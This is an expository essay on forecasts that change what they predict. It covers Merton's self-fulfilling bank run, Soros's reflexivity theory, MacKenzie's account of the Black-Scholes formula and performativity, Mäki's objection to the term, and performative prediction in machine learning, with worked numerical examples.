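A forecast that is correct on average may still be a poor one. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of about 0.5 is right on average, but people can't use it to tell whether the event will happen. If the forecaster announced 0 instead, the event would happen only once in a hundred times, so people could usually rely on the forecast. Its average squared error would be 0.01, compared with about 0.25 for the forecast of about 0.5, which is the largest error any forecast can have in this example.

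A correct forecast also need not be good for the people it concerns. Merton's bank has two fixed points, since a forecast that it will survive and a forecast that it will fail each come true if everyone believes them. Palacio-Vera calls people like the bank's depositors "trackers", because they do what they expect others to do, and people like the drivers "hermits", because they do the opposite. Among trackers, a forecaster may need to be believed more than to be well informed in order to be correct. Among hermits, a false forecast can do some good, as when the service that wrongly announced 0.8 left the road emptier than a correct forecast would have.

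### Soros's reflexivity

George Soros doubts that financial markets often reach a fixed point. He developed his theory of reflexivity under the influence of the philosopher Karl Popper, his tutor at the London School of Economics, and applied it during a long career as an investor. In 2013 the *Journal of Economic Methodology* published a symposium on the theory, for which Soros wrote the opening essay.

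The theory has two principles. The first, fallibility, is that participants in a situation never understand it perfectly. They can know individual facts, but their overall view will be biased, inconsistent or both. The second, reflexivity, is that these imperfect views influence the situation through people's actions.

Soros describes this as two functions of thinking that run in opposite directions. In the cognitive function, the world shapes people's views as they try to understand it. In the manipulative function, people act on their views to change the world to suit their interests. "Manipulative" here covers any deliberate action of this kind, not specifically the manipulation of indicators. When both functions operate at once, they interfere with each other, and people can no longer check their views against independent facts. Saying "I love you," unlike saying "It is raining," may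 change what it describes, because the listener may behave differently in response, and that may change the speaker's feelings.

Negative feedback in this loop brings people's views and the facts closer together, as when the traffic service corrects its forecast each day. Positive feedback drives them further apart, but cannot do so for ever. Soros thinks negative feedback is more common but positive feedback more important, because it can cause large movements both in prices and in the things prices are supposed to reflect.

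According to Soros, every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of a building doesn't depend on how readily banks lend. When credit becomes cheaper, economic activity picks up and property prices rise. Fewer borrowers default, so lending looks safer and banks relax their standards, which pushes prices up again. For a time, events seem to confirm the lenders' view. Eventually the gap between expectations and reality becomes too wide to ignore, and prices turn. By then debt is at its peak, so borrowers have to sell, which lowers prices further and tends to make busts faster than booms.

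He tells a similar story about the debt crisis of 1982. Banks judged the creditworthiness of countries such as Brazil by ratios like debt to national income, which they took to be objective. In the 1970s, as banks lent out the earnings of oil exporters, the ratios improved, which encouraged more lending. The boom ended after Paul Volcker raised American interest rates. The ratios misled the banks much as Campbell's corrupted indicators misled officials, but nobody needed to falsify the ratios, because the banks' own lending had made them look good.

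A bubble is only partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a property boom, reality moves towards what people believe, but their beliefs move faster, so the gap widens until the boom collapses. At Merton's bank, by contrast, the gap closes when the bank becomes as insolvent as people thought.

### The dispute over fixed points

Lucas's remedy relied on rational expectations, which put the economy at a fixed point where people's beliefs match, on average, the outcomes those beliefs help produce. Soros treats this as an extreme case of negative feedback that markets seldom reach. He objects to the remedy, not to the critique itself.

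Davis (2013), in *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World*, explains the disagreement by how errors combine. Under rational expectations, individuals' mistakes are unrelated and cancel out on average. If their errors are correlated, for instance because they follow the same rule of thumb, the average is wrong too, and people who act on it change the prices they are trying to predict. Davis cites models by William Brock and Cars Hommes that can produce bubbles and crashes when traders switch between forecasting rules according to how well each has recently performed. But removing correlated errors would not guarantee stability, because expecting everyone to run on a bank is rational if everyone does.

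Soros agrees with critics who say he is stating the obvious, though "only up to a point". He names Merton, Popper and John Maynard Keynes among those who had seen at least part of the idea before him. He replies that it is worth repeating because economists have ignored it and it contradicts some of their basic assumptions. This is a fair answer for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect all available information. It works less well for economics as a whole, because Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had addressed the problem directly in 1954.

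Notturno (2013), in *Soros and Popper*, agrees with Soros that mainstream economics has largely ignored reflexivity, but doubts that reflexivity is unique to social science or needs its own scientific method. Soros had proposed that social science should stop trying to meet the standards of physics. In a postscript, Soros partly gave way to another contributor, Eric Beinhocker, and accepted that this proposal could do more harm than good in the long term.

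Soros's theory is hard to falsify. He says that negative feedback can cut a boom short at any time, and his model doesn't predict when a boom will turn. A boom that continues, one that fades and one that crashes are therefore all consistent with it. He concedes that by Popper's standards both his theory and the efficient market hypothesis are, strictly speaking, pseudo-scientific. He defends his theory by saying that he did well when he bet on differences between his expectations and market prices. But one investor's success could be due to his skill or luck rather than his theory. Brock and Hommes's models are easier to test because they specify which rules traders use and when traders switch between them.

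Davis finds in Soros a second feedback loop that Merton's account lacks. In Merton's loop, people act on a belief, and their action changes the facts. In the second, people also learn about themselves by acting, and this can change what they want. A trader who has lived through a crash may have a different attitude to risk afterward as well as different forecasts. Economists usually take preferences as given, and Lucas counted them among the things that a change of policy does not affect. If Davis is right, even the parameters that Lucas hoped to rely on might shift with experience. Davis offers little direct evidence of this from financial markets, and draws mainly on research showing that people's choices between present and future rewards are inconsistent over time.

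## Performativity: theories and models that change what they describe

The beliefs that Merton and Soros wrote about were mostly rumours, prejudices and rules of thumb. But people also act on economic theories, and performativity is the thesis that doing so changes the economic processes the theories describe. MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) examines the thesis through the history of modern finance.

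The title comes from Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1953 that economic theory was an engine for analysing the world, not a photograph of it. Friedman was defending models with unrealistic assumptions, which he thought economists should judge by their predictions. MacKenzie uses the image differently, to argue that finance theory altered the markets it was meant to analyse.

### From use to effect

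MacKenzie's weakest level, generic performativity, means only that people such as traders, regulators or policymakers use some piece of economics. Using it may change nothing. For example, MacKenzie reads work by Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah as suggesting that game theory made little difference to the results of American radio spectrum auctions, although economists took much credit for applying it. If using the economics does make a difference, MacKenzie calls it effective performativity.

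Within effective performativity he picks out two special cases. Using a theory makes the world more like the theory in Barnesian performativity, and less like it in counterperformativity. Barnesian performativity is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied things, such as money, that exist because people treat them as existing. Index funds are a mild example of it. A standard model of share prices implied that all investors hold the same mix of risky assets, which was plainly untrue. Finance theory then encouraged the creation of funds that hold the shares in a market index, and the prediction became less untrue as these funds became popular.

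In *MacKenzie's Engine*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) suggests that it may be too easy to show that a theory is performed, because people produce markets by acting together and so, in a trivial sense, "perform" every market. MacKenzie's stronger levels avoid this problem because they require evidence that a market would have worked differently without the theory.

Barnesian performativity resembles Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, but Merton's prophecy starts as a false belief, and MacKenzie does not claim that finance theory was false or arbitrary. He also thinks the word "prophecy" overemphasizes belief. A model built into trading software or a risk-control procedure can affect prices even if the people using those tools doubt the model or have never heard of it.

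### What the option formula does

MacKenzie's main example is a formula for pricing options. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published it in 1973, and Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, derived it differently. A call option is the right to buy an asset, such as a share, at a set price on or before a set date, and a put option is the right to sell it.

To illustrate their method, suppose that borrowing is free and that a share costs 100 today and will cost either 120 or 90 in a month. A call option to buy the share for 100 will be worth 20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can get the same result by buying two-thirds of a share for 66.67, using 60 of borrowed money and 6.67 of their own. In a month this holding will be worth 80 or 60, which leaves 20 or nothing after the trader repays the loan. The option should therefore also cost 6.67. If it sold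 for 8, anyone could sell the option, buy the substitute and keep 1.33 whatever happened. Exploiting price differences in this way, at little or no risk, is called arbitrage.

The calculation depends on the size of the share's possible movements, but not on the chance that it will rise. If the share could go to 130 or 80, the same method would give a price of 12. The Black-Scholes formula applies this reasoning to a share whose price moves all the time, with a substitute that the trader constantly adjusts. Its inputs are the share price, the option's set price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, meaning how much its price fluctuates. Volatility is the only input that people cannot observe directly.

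The method also shows why traders' use of an arbitrary formula could not have made it true for long. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and their formula had given 13.33 in the first example, other traders could have sold options at that price, bought the substitute for 6.67 and kept the difference. Merton's false rumour faces no such check, since depositors who leave their money in the bank lose it if the run happens.

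### Chicago, 1973 to 1987

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options market, opened in the year the formula appeared. The formula assumed that people could trade without fees and without affecting prices, borrow and lend at the same interest rate, and freely sell shares they did not own. None of these assumptions was close to true in the early 1970s, and the formula only roughly matched actual option prices.

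Fischer Black sold printed sheets of option prices calculated from the formula, and traders carried the sheets onto the exchange floor. They could use these prices for "spreading", which meant buying options that looked cheap by the formula and selling others that looked expensive. This raised the prices of the cheap options and lowered those of the expensive ones, bringing both closer to the formula's values.

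The financial economist Mark Rubinstein carried out the most thorough early tests, using the exchange's own transaction records. MacKenzie considers the fit Rubinstein found for 1976 to 1978 good by the standards of social science. An exact fit was impossible because even the actual price was ambiguous. In one case, while Polaroid shares stayed at $37.50, one contract for a particular option sold at $3.25, eight at $3.375 and one at $3.50. The highest and lowest prices differed by about 7 per cent of the average, although none of the formula's inputs had changed. Rubinstein therefore used weighted averages and left out trades in the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when he thought prices were artificial.

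The fit improved further for options on share indices, which exchanges introduced in the early 1980s. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross called option pricing "the most successful theory not only in finance, but in all of economics", judging it by its ability to explain data (MacKenzie 2003, *An Equation and its Worlds*).

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 20 per cent, and futures on it (contracts to buy or sell at a set price later) fell by 29 per cent. In the formula's model of share prices, an index with a volatility of 20 per cent a year typically moves about 1.3 per cent in a day, so a fall more than fifteen times as large should practically never happen.

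Option prices have matched the formula less well since the crash. Traders can run the formula backwards to find the volatility that a given option price implies. If the formula were right, all options on the same index would imply the same volatility. But options that pay out after a steep fall have implied a higher volatility than others since the crash. Traders call this pattern the volatility skew, and it persisted when MacKenzie wrote almost two decades later.

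### How using a theory can undermine it

One possible cause of the crash, portfolio insurance, was itself an application of option theory. It was a technique for setting a minimum value for an investment fund. A put option on the fund's shares would do this, but a fund can also create a substitute for the put by trading, much as the trader in the example created a substitute for a call. The fund has to sell shares, or futures on them, as prices fall and buy them back as prices rise.

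One fund can do this without affecting the market. If many funds do it together, their sales push prices down, which makes them sell more, and the assumption that people can trade without moving prices no longer holds. *Counterperformativity*, an essay by MacKenzie and Bamford in New Left Review, describes a closely related mechanism in which people trade shares to offset the risk of an option and so change the market for those shares. MacKenzie and Bamford reserve the word counterperformativity for cases where using a model actively undermines its assumptions, because markets never match a model exactly.

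The crash may have been such a case, but MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance contributed to it. Prices would also have fallen if investors had panicked for other reasons.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management shows that arbitrage, which is supposed to bring prices into line with theory, can also destabilise a market. Merton and Scholes were partners in the fund. The success of the fund, and of an earlier group led by its founder, attracted imitators, and many firms came to hold overlapping positions. When Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August 1998, firms that had lost money there sold their other holdings. This moved prices against everyone with similar positions and forced more sales. MacKenzie attributes the fund's near-collapse mainly to this imitation, and thinks the details of its models mattered much less than people often suppose.

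### Did the formula make itself true?

A simpler possible explanation for the convergence of prices from 1973 to 1987 is that the formula was the right way to price options and traders took a few years to learn this. Traders who mispriced options would have lost money, so prices would have approached the correct values even if each trader had found them by experience.

MacKenzie's main reply is that the fit deteriorated after 1987. If the market had discovered the right way to price options, it is hard to see why traders stopped using it. A defender of the simpler explanation could answer that the crash taught traders they had underestimated the risk of a sudden fall, and that prices improved when they moved away from the formula. But then the earlier prices had converged on a formula that was wrong about crashes, and the defender still has to explain why they converged on that particular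 error. Widespread use of the formula would explain it, although traders who had never seen such a fall might have made the same mistake without the formula.

Spreading is better evidence because MacKenzie can point to a specific way that using the formula moved prices. Spreaders exploited the same discrepancies that Rubinstein measured. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) also argues that markets changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate. These changes are harder to credit to the theory, since trading costs, for example, can fall for many reasons. MacKenzie accepts that comparing prices before and after a theory comes into use cannot prove that the theory caused the change.

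Older options markets give the rival explanation some support. In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier tested a forerunner of the modern theory against the prices of options on French bonds and found a reasonable fit, although traders could not have been using his unpublished equations. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford, in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, show that investors in late nineteenth-century London already used systematic practical techniques to price options. So option prices followed some regular pattern before the formula existed. The formula may still have made prices more precise or more uniform, but that is a smaller effect than creating the pattern.

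Brisset's *On Performativity* (2017) argues that the Black-Scholes model never became self-fulfilling, and takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the underlying theory. This suggests that a theory's claims about things its users cannot control may stay false however many people use it. Traders can move an option's price to the value the formula gives, but this does not make the share price move only in the small steps that the formula assumes.

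MacKenzie had already conceded part of Brisset's objection in 2003, when he wrote that option theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true". His definition of Barnesian performativity requires only that the world become more like the theory, and option prices did so between 1973 and 1987. The objection is decisive only against the stronger claim that traders made the whole theory true.

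### Mäki's objection to the word

The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the term "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting a fact. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that economics does not work like this. Saying "I promise" is itself the promise, whereas publishing a formula can change prices only through ordinary cause and effect, as people learn it, believe it or at least find it useful, and trade on it.

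Austin himself had separated the act performed by saying something from its effect on the listener. Someone who says "I'll shoot you" makes a threat by saying it, and any alarm the listener feels is a separate effect. Mäki adds that a promise to pay 100 euros is a complete promise of exactly that amount, whereas Barnesian performativity can be a matter of degree.

MacKenzie had by then stopped using his earlier label, "Austinian" performativity, because readers took it to mean that the effect was purely linguistic. He wanted to stress the social conditions a theory needs to have an effect. For the option formula, these included the authority of economics and the model's simplicity and public availability. Mäki finds this a poor reason for the change, because Austin's conditions for a successful performative were also social and MacKenzie's definition stayed the same under the new name.

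Mäki is right about the word "performativity". He deliberately leaves aside MacKenzie's historical claim, but his objection shows what kind of evidence that claim needs. To show that a formula moved prices, one has to show that they would have been different without it. No such comparison is needed for a wedding, which is valid because the right person said the right words.

### Performative prediction

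In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning with performative prediction, a framework for cases where deploying a predictive model changes the data later used to evaluate it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed.

The letter θ now stands for the settings of a predictive model, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. The loss is a measure of prediction error. A model is *stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data it produces:

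θ_stable has the lowest average loss on D(θ_stable)

A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce:

θ_optimal has the lowest average loss on D(θ), for all possible θ

Suppose a bank predicts that each borrower will miss θ payments and charges more interest when θ is higher. Higher interest makes payments harder to keep up, so borrowers miss 1 + 0.5θ payments on average. If the bank minimizes squared error, its best prediction is the average number of missed payments in its data. A bank that starts with θ = 0 observes an average of 1 and retrains its model to predict 1. Borrowers then miss 1.5 payments on average, so the next prediction is 1.5, and the one after is 1.75. The predictions approach 2, which is stable because a prediction of 2 produces an average of 2.

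Each round of retraining halves the distance to 2, because borrowers respond to each extra predicted missed payment with half an additional missed payment. If they responded with 1.5, the predictions would run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep rising. In examples like this, retraining settles if the response is smaller than the change in the prediction and diverges if it is larger. More generally, Kehrenberg and colleagues report that retraining always reaches a stable model if the data change smoothly and gently enough with the model and the loss has a suitable shape.

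Whether the stable model is also optimal depends on what else changes. If only the average changes, a prediction of 2 is both. But suppose that higher interest also makes borrowers differ more from one another, so that the variance of missed payments is 0.5θ. The average loss is then the variance plus the square of the average error:

0.5θ + (1 − 0.5θ)²

At θ = 2 the prediction is right on average, but the loss is 1. The loss is lowest at θ = 1, where it is 0.75 even though the prediction is too low by 0.5 on average. This optimal model has a lower loss because it leads to outcomes that are easier to predict. A bank that retrained it would move away from θ = 1 and end up with a higher loss.

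The bank can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but to know that it is optimal, the bank must also know how borrowers would respond to every other model. Accuracy may not be the aim either. For example, a school's predictions will look wrong if it succeeds in helping pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating.

The randomised forecasts described earlier belong to this framework. Perdomo proves that forecasters can make them right within many different groups of people as well as overall. In many cases, learning to do so takes about as much data and computation as ordinary prediction. These forecasts are also stable in the sense above, but they can be far from optimal, as the earlier example showed.

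Perdomo writes that the same problem lies at the heart of the Lucas critique. D(θ) plays much the same part as Lucas's second equation, in which people's behaviour depends on the policy rule. Lucas's complaint about forecasters who kept re-estimating their equations also applies to retraining. A bank that retrains until its model is stable can predict well under that model and still not know what borrowers would do under a very different one. Finding the optimal model requires the kind of knowledge that Lucas wanted economists to have.

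Kehrenberg and colleagues present Goodhart's law as only one part of the framework. Borrowers who change their payment habits to get a better credit score fit the law in its popular form, as does a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. But when a navigation system recommends the fastest road and so many drivers take it that it becomes slow, nobody has manipulated anything. The bank's interest rates likewise affect borrowers who know nothing about the model.

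### Policy and theory as causes

Lucas attributes the change to a new policy rule, while MacKenzie attributes it to the use of the theory itself, which can alter prices even when every government policy stays the same. Both causes can be present at once. In the earlier Phillips curve example, the authorities raised inflation because they expected from the fitted line that unemployment would fall, and their use of the line made it fail. MacKenzie could call this counterperformativity. But if a government that had never heard of the Phillips curve had raised inflation to pay for a war, people would have revised their expectations in the same way and the line would have shifted just as far. By contrast, spreading in Chicago could not have moved option prices towards the formula if no trader had been using it.
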